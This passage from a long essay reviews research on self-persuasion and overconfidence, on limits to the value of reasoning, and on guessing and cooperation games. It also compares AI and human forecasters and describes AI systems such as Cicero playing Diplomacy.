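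Participants who had to make Mark sound likeable stopped watching sooner if the videos that showed him in a good light came first. They also came to like him more, and other participants found their speeches more convincing. People who had to criticise him showed the reverse pattern. Trivers predicted this sequence, in which a motive biases the search for information, the biased search produces a sincere belief, and the sincere belief makes the person more persuasive. But the last step may have another explanation. A writer who has seen only Mark's good side has nothing awkward to leave out, so the speech might be more convincing because of its material rather than the writer's sincerity.

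Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2019), in *Strategically delusional*, looked for the same process in people's beliefs about themselves. They gave 600 Americans a 30-question general-knowledge quiz online. Half then wrote an essay to convince reviewers that they had done well, and afterwards estimated their own scores, with a prize for accuracy. The other half made the estimate first. The two halves had almost the same real scores, but those who wrote the essay first believed, on average, that they had got 0.65 more questions right. They also thought they had beaten 73% of other participants, compared with 70% in the other half.

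Before these tasks, some participants could choose ten of their quiz answers to check. Those about to write the essay had got 80% of their checked answers right, compared with 67% for those about to estimate their score. Soldà and colleagues interpret this as a biased search for good news, but the essay writers' 80% was about the same as their score on the whole quiz. The other group departed further from their overall score because they chose questions they found hard, perhaps because checking doubtful answers is a good way to work out a score. In a laboratory replication with 100 Australian students, the essay writers did flatter themselves, as the share of right answers was 12 percentage points higher among those they checked than in the whole quiz.

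The evidence for other predictions was weaker. Soldà and colleagues expected essay writing to inflate people's beliefs most when they could choose their own feedback, but found no clear evidence of this. Reviewers of the online essays guessed slightly higher scores for people who wrote before estimating their own scores, 22.4 compared with 21.8. But reviewers did not clearly overestimate one group more than the other, and in the laboratory the difference in their guesses was not significant.

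Soldà and colleagues still conclude that the extra confidence made people more persuasive, using the order of the tasks to estimate its effect. But the order might have changed the essays in other ways. Someone who has just carefully estimated their own score may write more cautiously even if their opinion of themselves is the same. The essay writers also reported their beliefs only after writing, so arguing may have convinced them. In the Munich experiment, by contrast, people's confidence rose before they had said anything to anyone.

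### Experienced debaters

Competitive debaters usually have much more practice in persuading people, and more reason to care about it, than participants in a laboratory. Tournaments assign sides at random, so any difference in belief between the two sides must come from the assignment. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments. The debaters learned the topic and their side only 15 minutes before speaking. Just before the debate began, they answered questions about relevant facts and predicted which side would win most of the debates on the same topic in other rooms, with prizes for accuracy.

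After fifteen minutes of preparation, debaters arguing for the motion were about 7 percentage points more likely than their opponents to believe a factual statement that supported it. They also rated their side's chance of winning in the other rooms, where their own skill could make no difference, 6 points higher than their opponents did. Neither an hour of listening to both sides nor raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 clearly changed these gaps. More experienced debaters showed only about half as much bias about facts, but just as much about the strength of their side.

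These effects are smaller than those in most laboratory experiments. Schwardmann and colleagues found an average effect of 0.18 SD in their tournaments, compared with 0.87 SD in seven laboratory studies of people arguing, bargaining or giving advice. They suggest that earlier researchers may have picked especially divisive topics, or that journals may have been more willing to publish large effects. When other researchers exactly replicated one of the seven studies, on a mock trial, they found an effect about half the original size. The Munich experiments on people's own test performance found an effect of 0.31 SD, close to the figures for debaters' beliefs about facts (0.26) and about their side's chances (0.23). A persuasive goal therefore probably shifts people's beliefs by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

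The evidence that these beliefs helped anyone win is weak. Debaters whose beliefs happened to suit their side got very slightly higher marks from the judges, even when the researchers used beliefs recorded before sides were assigned. But the effect was only marginally significant, and Schwardmann and colleagues say it needs confirming. Skilled debaters may be able to argue well for almost anything, in which case sincerity would add little.

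### Overconfidence and status

When groups can't easily tell who is able, they may give status to whoever seems confident. Cameron Anderson and three colleagues tested this in *A status-enhancement account of overconfidence* (2012). In several of their six studies, people who overrated themselves gained higher status in their groups, including groups that had been together for some time. Overconfident people behaved in ways that made them look competent. Wanting status also seems to encourage overconfidence, since people rated themselves more highly after the researchers prompted them to want it. A confident start could have lasting effects, because the students who took charge early in Redhead and colleagues' groups tended to look more talented a few weeks later.

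The social benefit of overconfidence may depend on what the group values. Von Hippel and colleagues followed almost 1,000 Australian schoolboys for two years. Scientific American reports that boys who overrated their athletic ability became more popular over time, but those who overrated their intelligence did not, possibly because their classmates cared more about sport. Neither kind of overconfidence predicted better mental health or performance, which counts against the idea that people overrate themselves mainly to feel good or to try harder.

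According to Big Think's account of *When overconfidence is revealed to others*, by Kennedy, Anderson and Moore, people still gave overconfident individuals more status after learning that their high opinion of themselves was unearned. *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (Tenney, Meikle and colleagues, 2019) found that the effect of being exposed depends on how the person has expressed the confidence. People who had made confident claims in words lost their advantage when others saw their performance, and came off worse than cautious people. People who had shown confidence only through posture and tone of voice usually kept their advantage, because they had said nothing that anyone could prove wrong.

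This only partly supports von Hippel and Trivers. They expect people to forgive a sincere mistake more readily than a lie, but listeners often can't tell the two apart. In Tenney and colleagues' experiments, having been vague helped people more.

### Is it an adaptation, and is it self-deception?

Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist who studies reasoning, told Scientific American that overconfidence may backfire in the long run. Most of the experiments last an hour or two, and participants never have to do a job that their overconfidence helped them get. An overconfident surgeon might impress an interview panel and then take on operations that are too difficult. The schoolboys who overrated themselves at football stayed popular for two years, but that mistake is fairly harmless. The strength of Mercier's objection depends on how often people check results and whether they blame the right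 person when things go wrong.

Mercier also thinks the term "self-deception" is misleading, because no part of a person deliberately fools another part. On Trivers's strict definition, researchers would have to show that people still hold the truth somewhere outside consciousness, and the experiments don't show this. In the Munich study, contestants may have remembered the puzzles they solved more readily than the ones they missed, without working out an accurate estimate. Their motive still changed what they believed, and listeners respond to the resulting confidence however it came about, so for the study of influence the dispute is mostly about terminology.

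The bias may have evolved because it helps people persuade, but it could also be a by-product of how people reason. Mercier and the anthropologist Dan Sperber have proposed that human reasoning developed to produce arguments for one's own side, and that people convince themselves in the process. The debaters' behaviour offers some support for this. They thought of almost one more argument for their own side than for the other, and Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that this imbalance accounts for 14% of the bias about facts and 44% of the bias about which side would win. Someone who spends 15 minutes looking for reasons on one side, and forgets to allow for that, will end up biased whether or not the bias is useful.

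People can also talk themselves into a belief for other reasons. Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith (1959) paid people to tell others that a dull task was enjoyable. Those who received $1 later rated the task much more highly than those who received $20. If people deceive themselves to become more persuasive, a larger reward for persuading should produce more self-deception. Festinger argued that people who had lied for almost nothing needed to justify it to themselves. However, participants rated the task after telling the lie, when believing it could no longer help them persuade anyone, so the experiment doesn't rule out that people also deceive themselves beforehand to be more persuasive.

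Several researchers published commentaries alongside the 2011 article. In *Self-deception is adaptive in itself*, Egan (2011) argues that self-deception may have evolved for its direct value to the individual, without any need to fool others. Prelec and two co-authors (2011) object that von Hippel and Trivers ignore the moral discomfort of lying, which could lead people to deceive themselves even when nobody would detect the lie. The Munich follow-up found no sign of this motive, but people may not feel very guilty about overstating a test score to a stranger in an experiment.

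Prelec and his co-authors also ask why anyone should find a self-deceiver credible. If listeners know that people tend to overrate themselves, they can discount what they hear. Suppose every job applicant overstates their ability by 10 points and employers subtract 10. Exaggerating no longer gives anyone an advantage, but an honest applicant looks 10 points worse than they are, so everyone has to keep doing it. Similarly, if everyone had a university degree, people would still need one even though it no longer set them apart. Self-deception could persist mainly because people who stopped would be underrated.

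### When the wrong person is more convincing

Employers could correct for exaggeration if everyone exaggerated equally, but some people exaggerate more than others. Suppose one candidate deserves a rating of 70 out of 100 and thinks she deserves 75, while another deserves 60 and thinks he deserves 80. An employer who subtracts the average exaggeration, 12.5 points, will rate the first candidate at 62.5 and the second at 67.5, and hire the less able one. To avoid this mistake, the employer needs other evidence of ability, such as past work.

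Politicians often compete in this way, because voters can rarely measure their competence. *Leadership & overconfidence* (Moore and Bazerman, 2023) describes an arms race in which each politician tries to look more confident than their rivals. Voters who treat confidence as a sign of competence may then elect incompetent leaders and get misguided policies. The Swedish politicians in the army records had above-average test scores, so elections don't reward confidence alone. But Swedish parties can watch their candidates at work for years before moving them up the list, which a voter watching a televised debate can't do.

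Persuaders can also lose money by believing their own claims. Schwardmann and colleagues point to research on financial advisers who put their own savings into the poorly performing funds they earned commission for selling. During the housing bubble before the 2008 crash, sales staff at mortgage companies did worse with their own property investments than colleagues in other departments. These investments suggest sincere belief, since people who knew a product was bad would hardly have bought it themselves. But selling may not have caused the belief, because optimists may choose to work in sales.

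Greater intelligence might help someone see through a salesman's confidence, but it might also help them find reasons for what they already want to believe. Either way, it doesn't guarantee influence over others. A person who reasons well will often see that a question is uncertain and say so, and may then lose the argument to someone who hasn't noticed the uncertainty. The more accurate person has the best chance of persuading listeners who can soon check who was right. Where results take years to appear, or depend on many people, the more confident person may be promoted before anyone can tell.

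## What extra reasoning ability buys

A person who loses an argument to a more confident rival may still make better decisions than the rival. The size of this advantage depends on how far thinking can improve the decision, and often on how well the person can predict other people.

### Deciding with limited time

Economists in the mid-twentieth century usually modelled people as if they knew all their options, could work out every consequence and always chose the best. In the 1950s the American social scientist Herbert Simon objected that nobody can do this. Even in chess, where both players see the whole board, there are far more possible games than anyone could examine. Simon used the term "bounded rationality" for decision-making within limits of information, time and computing capacity. He thought people usually "satisfice", meaning they decide what would be good enough and take the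 first option that meets that standard.

One of Simon's examples was a person selling a house, who has to accept or refuse each bid without knowing what the next one will be. Suppose bids are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, and waiting for each one costs *c*. If the seller already has a bid of *r*, the next one will be higher with probability (100 − *r*)/100, and will then be better by (100 − *r*)/2 on average. Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as

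(100 − *r*)²/200 > *c*

so the seller should take the first bid above 100 − √(200*c*). If waiting costs 2, that standard is 80. The seller will see five bids on average, spend 10 on waiting and sell for about 90, which leaves 80.

The same arithmetic applies to thinking if *c* is the effort of working out what an option is worth. Someone who needs a quarter as much effort per option as the first person should hold out for 90 and will be left with 90 on average. To reach 99, they would have to need only 1/400 as much effort as the first person. Better reasoning helps at every stage, but the gains shrink because no option is worth more than 100. If a rare option were worth 10,000, as a great invention might be, a mind that could search much further might gain enormously.

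Simon compared rational behaviour to a pair of scissors whose blades are the mind's capacity and the structure of its surroundings. We therefore can't tell how rationally someone will behave from their mental capacity alone.

### Mistakes or useful shortcuts?

From the early 1970s, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky studied the shortcuts, or heuristics, people use to judge probabilities. In their best-known problem, Linda is a bright, outspoken woman who cared about social justice as a student. Most people think she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. She can't be, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman and Tversky suggested that people judge how well a description fits Linda and treat the answer as a probability.

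Another experiment used a wheel of fortune that the researchers had rigged to stop at 10 or 65. People who saw it stop at 10 estimated that African countries made up 25% of the United Nations' members, while those who saw 65 estimated 45%, even though the number on the wheel had nothing to do with the question.

The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that such experiments make people look more foolish than they are. If researchers ask how many of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers, and how many are feminist bank tellers, far fewer people make the mistake. Using whole numbers also makes medical test results easier to understand. Suppose 10 women in 1,000 have breast cancer, and a scan detects 8 of them but also gives a false alarm for 95 of the 990 healthy women. Then only 8 of the 103 women with a positive scan have cancer. When Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage (1995) gave people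 problems like this as percentages, about 16% of answers used the right reasoning, compared with 46% when the problems used whole numbers of people.

Gigerenzer also argued that a shortcut can be more accurate than a full calculation. The economists Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal (2009) tested 14 mathematical methods for dividing money among investments, and none consistently did better than splitting it equally. The complicated methods have to estimate future returns from past ones, and the errors in those estimates cancel out the benefit of the cleverer calculation. For a portfolio of 25 assets, the economists calculated that the textbook method would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat an equal split.

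Kahneman and Tversky accepted that heuristics usually work well, and Gigerenzer accepts that people go wrong on some problems. They disagree mainly about how often ordinary life resembles those problems. Both sets of findings imply that the value of careful reasoning varies a lot. It helps a great deal with the Linda problem, which contains everything needed to solve it, but it may add nothing to an investment decision if the data are too poor to support the calculation.

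### Are cleverer people less biased?

In 2012 *The New Yorker* published "Why Smart People Are Stupid", about a study by the psychologists Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich. *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the magazine got the study wrong. West and colleagues accepted that cleverer people do better on most standard bias problems. Their own finding was about the bias blind spot, the tendency to notice biases in others but not in oneself.

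West and colleagues described several common biases to students and asked how prone they and other students were to each one. Most thought they were less biased than others. Those with higher test scores, and those who enjoyed thinking hard, showed a slightly larger gap between the two ratings. Greater accuracy doesn't seem to explain the larger gap, because when students were given problems that tested the same biases, those who claimed to be less biased were generally no better at avoiding them.

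A clever person may therefore make fewer mistakes on a probability puzzle and still be no better at noticing when their own judgement needs checking. The correlations were modest, so this is weak evidence that intelligence makes the blind spot worse, but better evidence that intelligence does not remove it.

Dan Kahan, Ellen Peters and colleagues (2017) made a stronger claim about politics in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*. They gave 1,111 Americans a table of results from an invented study of a skin cream. Among patients who used the cream, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Among those who didn't, 107 got better and 21 got worse. The cream seems to do harm, since 75% of the patients who used it improved, compared with 84% of those who didn't. Many people wrongly conclude that it works because 223 is the biggest number. People with high numeracy, meaning skill with numbers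 and a habit of using them, were much more likely to read the table correctly.

Other participants saw the same numbers presented as results from cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns. Some tables showed crime falling after a ban and others showed it rising. Participants now did better when the correct answer suited their politics. That advantage was about 25 percentage points among the less numerate and about 45 among the highly numerate. Kahan and colleagues suggested that numerate people accept the obvious answer if they like it and do the harder calculation only if they don't.

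Later studies found less support for this effect. Two psychologists testing a way to reduce bias reported failing to replicate it, although Kahan objected that their sample was smaller and varied less in numeracy and ideology. Emil Persson and colleagues then ran a large replication with the analysis fixed in advance, *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021). People again favoured answers that suited their politics, but there was no good evidence that this bias grew steadily with numeracy. Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large probability sample of Americans.

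The political bias is probably real, but the claim that skill with numbers makes it worse is doubtful. The bias also has a partly innocent explanation. A person who has read a lot of evidence that gun bans work has some reason to distrust a table that shows the opposite, just as a physicist would distrust a table showing that objects fall upwards. The experiments can't easily distinguish this kind of distrust from party loyalty.

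### Reasoning as a tool for argument

People often use reasoning to support conclusions they already hold. Mercier and Sperber's theory that reasoning evolved for argument would explain this, since a bias towards one's own side would then be no more a defect in reasoning than it is in a barrister. The theory also predicts that people will be lazy about their own arguments, because a weak one does little harm if the listener points out the flaw, and strict about other people's, because they need to avoid being misled.

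An experiment by Emmanuel Trouche, Mercier and colleagues (2016) supports this prediction. Participants solved some reasoning problems and explained their answers. They then judged explanations presented as other people's, one of which was their own. More than half of those who didn't notice the trick rejected their own argument. They were more likely to reject it if it was wrong, so they had been able to spot the flaw but had not looked for it.

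The education researcher David Perkins (1985) asked people for reasons on both sides of public questions. Those with higher IQs gave more reasons for their own side but hardly any more for the other. By default, people seem to use extra intelligence to make a better case for their own side.

It is less clear that reasoning evolved for argument. A hunter working out where a wounded animal has gone also has to reason, with nobody to convince, and a barrister who never considers the other side's case will lose to one who does. Whatever the origin of these habits, they limit how far a clever arguer can get, because listeners who are careless about their own arguments may be quite careful about a stranger's.

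### Outguessing other people

Even perfect logic can fail against people who are not perfectly logical. In a game that economists use to study this, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins.

The average can't be above 100, so the target can't be above 67, and nobody has a reason to guess higher than that. If everyone realises this, the target can't be above 44, so nobody should guess higher than 44, and so on down to 0. Zero is the game's Nash equilibrium, meaning that if everyone chooses it, no player can do better by switching.

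But players usually don't reason all the way to 0. If guesses average 35, the target is about 23, and a player who guesses 0 will lose to many people who thought less. Suppose a player who does no reasoning picks 50. A player who takes one step assumes everyone else picks 50 and guesses two thirds of that. Each further step multiplies the guess by two thirds.

| Steps of reasoning | Guess | Distance from the target of 23.3 |
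|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 26.7 |
| 1 | 33.3 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 8.5 |
| 4 | 9.9 | 13.5 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 23.3 |

In this game, reasoning without limit about perfectly logical opponents works nearly as badly as not reasoning at all. A very intelligent player would see that other people stop reasoning early and would guess about 23. But the player would need to know roughly where those people stop, and can't work that out by logic. The winning number was 13 when the economist Richard Thaler ran the game in the *Financial Times* in 1997, and 21.6 when the Danish newspaper *Politiken* ran it in 2005 with more than 19,000 entrants. A genius who knew nothing about either paper's readers could not have told which contest needed the lower guess.

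Players can learn about opponents they meet repeatedly. Gill and Prowse (2016), in *Cognitive Ability, Character Skills, and Learning to Play Equilibrium*, tested whether cleverer people learn faster. They gave 780 students at the University of Arizona a Raven's matrices test and divided each session into top and bottom halves by score. The students then played ten rounds in fixed groups of three, and whoever guessed closest to 70% of the average guess won $6 each round. They knew which half each opponent came from and saw all three guesses after every round.

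In the first round the cleverer students had no detectable advantage. Their average guess was 42.9, compared with 43.6 for the others. But in groups that mixed the two halves, the cleverer students earned $3.56 more over the ten rounds. Players earned $20 on average, so a cleverer student made about $21.80 and a less clever one about $18.20. The gap per round tended to widen, and by the last round it was 79 cents, equivalent to winning about 40% of the time instead of 27%.

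The two kinds of student made very similar guesses on average in these mixed groups, so the cleverer ones didn't win just by choosing lower numbers. They seem to have been better at predicting what their particular opponents would do next. Gill and Prowse fitted a model in which the simplest player copies the previous round's average, the next chooses the best response to that player, and so on. Cleverer students reasoned more steps ahead, especially when their opponents were clever too. The less clever students didn't adjust to their opponents' ability.

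Nearly everyone still thought too few steps ahead. By the model's estimates, the cleverer students each earned about $4.60 less than they would have with the best strategy for their situation, and the less clever students in mixed groups earned $7.75 less. Even in groups drawn entirely from the top half, play in the last two rounds was perfect, with all three players choosing 0, only 29% of the time, compared with 13% in groups from the bottom half.

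Gill and Prowse gave personality questionnaires to 270 of the students, and the more agreeable and emotionally stable ones also earned more. Intelligence had about a 75% larger effect on choices than these traits did.

This is some of the best evidence that reasoning ability helps people outplay one another, because the students took the test before the game and were matched at random. The advantage was moderate, even though everyone knew the rules and got complete feedback within seconds. Three able students playing one another earned the same total as three less able ones, since each round had one prize. Outside the laboratory, people might take years to find out how a rival reasons, or never find out.

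Experts can also have good reasons to depart from perfectly logical play. In the centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to take the larger share of a pot of money, which ends the game, or to pass, which makes the pot grow. The player with the last turn earns more by taking the money, so the player before earns more by taking it first, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier turn, back to the opening move. Gill and Prowse describe two studies of this game with chess players. Every grandmaster who moved first stopped the game immediately in the first study, but none did in the second, a close replication. Grandmasters can follow the argument, so those in the second study presumably expected their opponents to pass as well, which would leave both with more money.

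### Noise and missing information

Some things are hard to predict however well one reasons. Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the probability they gave and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Suppose that, on all the evidence anyone could have, an event has probability *p*, and a forecaster says *q*. The average score is

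*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

Only the last term depends on the forecaster. If the true chance is 70%, someone who says 50% scores 0.25 on average, someone who says 60% scores 0.22, and a perfect reasoner, who says 70%, scores 0.21. The remaining 0.21 comes from missing information, and more thinking about the same evidence will not remove it.

A better reasoner sometimes finds new evidence, or notices that a neglected fact matters. That moves *p* closer to 0 or 1 and so lowers the limit. But new information can have diminishing returns. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors grow until they make the forecast useless. If errors double every day, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more accurately extends useful forecasts by only ten days, because 2¹⁰ is about a thousand. The next ten days require another thousandfold improvement.

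Close contests are hard to predict for a similar reason. When leading AI models forecast a sports tournament in summer 2026, they did well on lopsided matches and badly on close ones, even though their briefings on the close ones were the most detailed. The differences between the models stayed small.

However, a small advantage can be worth a lot when it can be used many times. Suppose better judgement raises the chance of winning an even-money bet from 50% to 52%. After 1,000 independent bets of the same size, the chance of being ahead is about 89%, and after 10,000 it is over 99.9%. Casinos make their money this way. Noise therefore limits the value of intelligence much more when everything depends on one gamble, such as a coup or a war, than when a trader makes thousands of small decisions.

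### Forecasting as a test

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent years collecting predictions from political and economic experts and found that they barely beat chance. He later identified a small group who did much better, whom he called superforecasters. His Forecasting Research Institute now runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, explains that giving every event a 50% chance scores 50 on this benchmark and perfect foresight scores 100. Ordinary people average 62.8, superforecasters 68.9 and the best specialised AI systems 68.8.

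Perfection is an unfair standard for forecasters, because nobody knows how predictable the events were. Harford uses that standard when he concludes that both people and machines are much closer to guessing than to perfection. On this scale, a forecaster who is 89% sure of every answer, and right 89% of the time, scores about 69. If the available evidence could support no more certainty than that, superforecasters would already be doing as well as possible. An ordinary person's score of 62.8 corresponds to being about 83% sure of every answer and right equally often.

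The comparison between AI and people on ForecastBench is less precise than its decimal scores make it look. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, on different questions from the AI systems, and the Forecasting Research Institute adjusts for difficulty with a statistical method that becomes less reliable over time. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, describes the results as more consistent with a tie than with an AI lead. It also reports that a system from Cassi AI had ranked above the superforecasters for the first time on questions taken from prediction markets. These questions often concern one-off events, for which looking up past data helps less.

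*The copier line*, a critical analysis of the same benchmark, compares forecasters with the market price they saw alongside each question. Of 527 forecasters, 442 did worse than if they had copied the price, and none demonstrably beat it. A market price combines what many people know, so it is hard to improve on by thinking harder about public information. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes the related objection that an AI system that leans on market prices will overreact whenever the market does. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the matter because it sells superforecasters' predictions. It says that AI has not matched its forecasters in work for clients, but admits that the sample is small.

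Live tournaments avoid some of these problems, because people and machines answer the same questions at the same time. In September 2026 AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to anyone that no AI had won before (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, 2026). In the summer 2025 Cup, a bot built on a general-purpose model had come 37th, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. The systems near the top a year later were mostly specialised, and *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) counted five AI systems in the top ten that August. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, had written a year earlier that language models still couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

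Metaculus also pits a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie (*p* = 0.935). They had won by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Individual professionals still took the top four places that summer and six of the top ten, down from nine the season before.

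We would expect the best people and the best bots to tie if both were close to the limit of what anyone can predict. We would also see a tie for a short time if bots were on their way past human ability. The results so far can't distinguish these two explanations. If the bots keep improving and the gap between them and the professionals stays near zero, that will be evidence for a limit.

Forecasting also tests only part of what someone seeking power needs to know. A politician needs to predict what will happen *if* she makes a certain promise. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts at the institute thought AI had improved since but was still behind the best superforecasters.

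Forecasting cause and effect is harder still. If a bad economy makes a party more likely to win an election, a forecast may link its victory to a weak economy even if voting for it does no harm. Causal forecasts are also difficult to check because events can't be rerun. Researchers at the institute are therefore using Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations, where they can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

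Forecasters are also weak at predicting events without precedent. Alexander notes that in summer 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous unsolved problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI did solve one that year. One such surprise is weak evidence of poor forecasting, but forecasters have underestimated AI progress year after year.

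### Games in which AI negotiates

In chess, better reasoning brings an overwhelming advantage. Under the standard rating formula, a player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score 91% of the points on average, and a player rated 800 points above is expected to score 99%. Chess has no hidden information, and each player's gain is the other's loss. Any two-player game with the second property, including two-player poker, has a strategy that won't lose on average whatever the opponent does. A machine can find a good approximation of that strategy by playing against itself, without any information about people.

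That guarantee disappears when several players can form alliances. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players each command a European power before the First World War. They negotiate in private, then all reveal their moves at once, and nothing forces them to keep their promises. A player can rarely advance without someone else's help. Self-play is a poor guide here. Like the player who guesses 0, a machine that has only played copies of itself may plan for moves that no human would make.

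Researchers at Meta dealt with this in Cicero, an AI system that they entered in an online Diplomacy league in 2022. Cicero used the board and the conversations to predict what each player would do. It then searched for moves that scored well on

expected result − λ × distance from human-like play

where λ is a number that sets how strongly the system sticks to human habits. If λ is zero, it pursues the best result and ignores those habits. If λ is very large, it only imitates people. A value in between lets the system improve on human play while its moves still make sense to human partners. A language model then wrote messages to fit the planned moves, and filters removed messages that were nonsensical or gave too much away.

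Over 40 games against 82 people, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game. Its opponents didn't know they were playing a machine. The games allowed only five minutes of negotiation per turn, which probably helped Cicero because it could keep up six conversations at once.

Cicero seems to have won mainly through better tactics, not persuasion. In a later study, Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) had people play about two dozen more games with Cicero and analysed the messages. Cicero usually won, but it was worse than people at persuading and deceiving. A player who chooses moves very well can win without being very persuasive, provided that other players find its proposals useful enough to cooperate.

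More recent systems need far less special training. *DipLLM* (Xu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) adapted a language model to choose orders for one unit at a time instead of for the whole army at once, which greatly reduces the number of combinations to consider. The model outperformed Cicero after training on 1.5% as much data. This is an advance in choosing moves, and we can learn little from it about negotiation. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) introduced software that lets ordinary language models play the full game, including negotiation, with no special training. Larger models did best, though smaller ones still played adequately.

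These results fit the idea that more capable models do better in a game that mixes planning with negotiation. But beating other models doesn't show that a model can outmanoeuvre people, who may respond to different arguments. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) points out that most research has recorded who won rather than how they negotiated. This makes it hard to tell whether the larger models win by talking or by planning. Every player in Diplomacy also starts with a place in the negotiations and an army of roughly the same size as the others', whereas a newcomer to real politics first has to get both access and power from other people.

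## Whether intelligence pays more for groups than for individuals

Gill and Prowse's guessing game had one prize per round, so a player could win only if the others lost. But in much of life, people who trade, farm or fight together can all end up better off than they would alone, so a group of good reasoners might gain far more by cooperating than its members could by outwitting one another. Some writers think intelligence leads to power mainly through such cooperation.

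### Thinking ahead in repeated games

The prisoner's dilemma is a simple game about the temptation to cheat. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or cheat, without consulting each other. In one version, each gets 48 points if both cooperate and 25 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 50 and the other player gets 12. Someone who plays only once gets more points by cheating, whatever the other player does.

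Now suppose that after each round there is a probability δ that the same two people will play another. If the partner cooperates until someone cheats and then cheats for good, cheating gains 2 points now but costs 23 points in every later round. The expected number of later rounds is δ/(1 − δ), so cheating pays only if

2 > 23δ/(1 − δ)

which means δ has to be below 0.08. If δ is 0.75, three more rounds will follow on average, and a player who cheats gives up 69 points to gain 2. A player who looks only at the current round will miss this.

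Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos used this game in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2016; journal version 2019) to test whether cleverer groups cooperate more. Their participants were 792 students at the University of Warwick in England, almost none of whom had studied game theory. In the main version, students took a Raven's matrices test and came back two days later to play for 45 minutes with others who had similar scores. They played each repeated game with a new, anonymous partner. The researchers didn't explain how they had formed the groups, and of about 100 students they asked afterwards, only one or two guessed that it was by intelligence.

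High-scoring and low-scoring groups cooperated about equally often at first. Over the session, cooperation rose to between 80% and 90% in the high-scoring groups but stayed at about 40% in the low-scoring ones. Small differences in behaviour seem to have added up to this gap. Students in the low-scoring groups were less likely to cooperate after their partner had just done so, and more likely to cheat when both had been cooperating. Proto and colleagues compare this to a known lapse in which people can state a rule but forget to apply it. High scorers were at least as quick as low scorers to punish a partner who cheated, which may have taught others to cooperate.

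Two other versions of the experiment help to explain the gap. In one, the players faced no temptation, because they lost points immediately if they left a successful partnership. High-scoring and low-scoring groups cooperated equally well. In the other, the chance of another round was only one half, and cooperation was low in both kinds of group, apart from one high-scoring session. Cheating a reliable partner would still have been a mistake, but trusting a stranger was riskier. If strangers either cooperate until cheated or always cheat, a player should start by cooperating when the chance of meeting a cooperator is above 16% in the longer game or 38% in the shorter one. The cleverer students cooperated more when looking ahead gave them a strong reason to, so the gap can't be explained simply by their being nicer.

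The experiment also separates the effect of a person's own intelligence from that of the people around them. Sessions that mixed high and low scorers did about as well as the high-scoring sessions. A student with a given test score earned about 3 points less per round in a low-scoring session than in a mixed one, which is direct evidence that people can earn more when their companions are cleverer.

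All the players were students at one university, so even the low scorers were probably above average in intelligence. People outside a laboratory can deal with cheats by talking, choosing their partners or leaving, but the players could do none of these. Their cooperation also harmed nobody else. Two companies that secretly agree to keep prices high face much the same game, but if they cooperate well, their customers pay more. The ability to cooperate can therefore make a group's members richer and also give the group power over outsiders.

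### Jones on national test scores

The economist Garett Jones applies this idea to whole countries. In *Hive Mind*, he calls it the paradox of IQ that test scores predict only modest differences in wages within a country but enormous differences in productivity between countries. The World Economic Forum's *Why your nation's IQ matters more than your own* (2015) puts the figures at 1% more income per IQ point within a country and 6% across countries. A ten-point gap would then correspond to about 10% more income for a person, but almost 80% more for a country.

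Jones points out that people with higher test scores are, on average, more patient and cooperative. Patient people save more, which pays for machines and buildings that other people also use. Cooperative people make it easier to do business and run an honest government. Jones also thinks that high scorers are more likely to vote for policies that help markets work, that they make better use of technologies that depend on teams, and that people tend to copy the habits of those around them.

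Suppose making a product takes ten steps, each done by a different person, and a mistake at any step ruins it. If each person does their step correctly 95% of the time, 60% of the products will work. Replacing one of the ten with someone who is right 99% of the time raises that only to 62%, but replacing all ten with such people raises it to 90%. An employer therefore has little reason to pay much more for one careful worker in a careless team, even though a country full of careful workers would be much richer.

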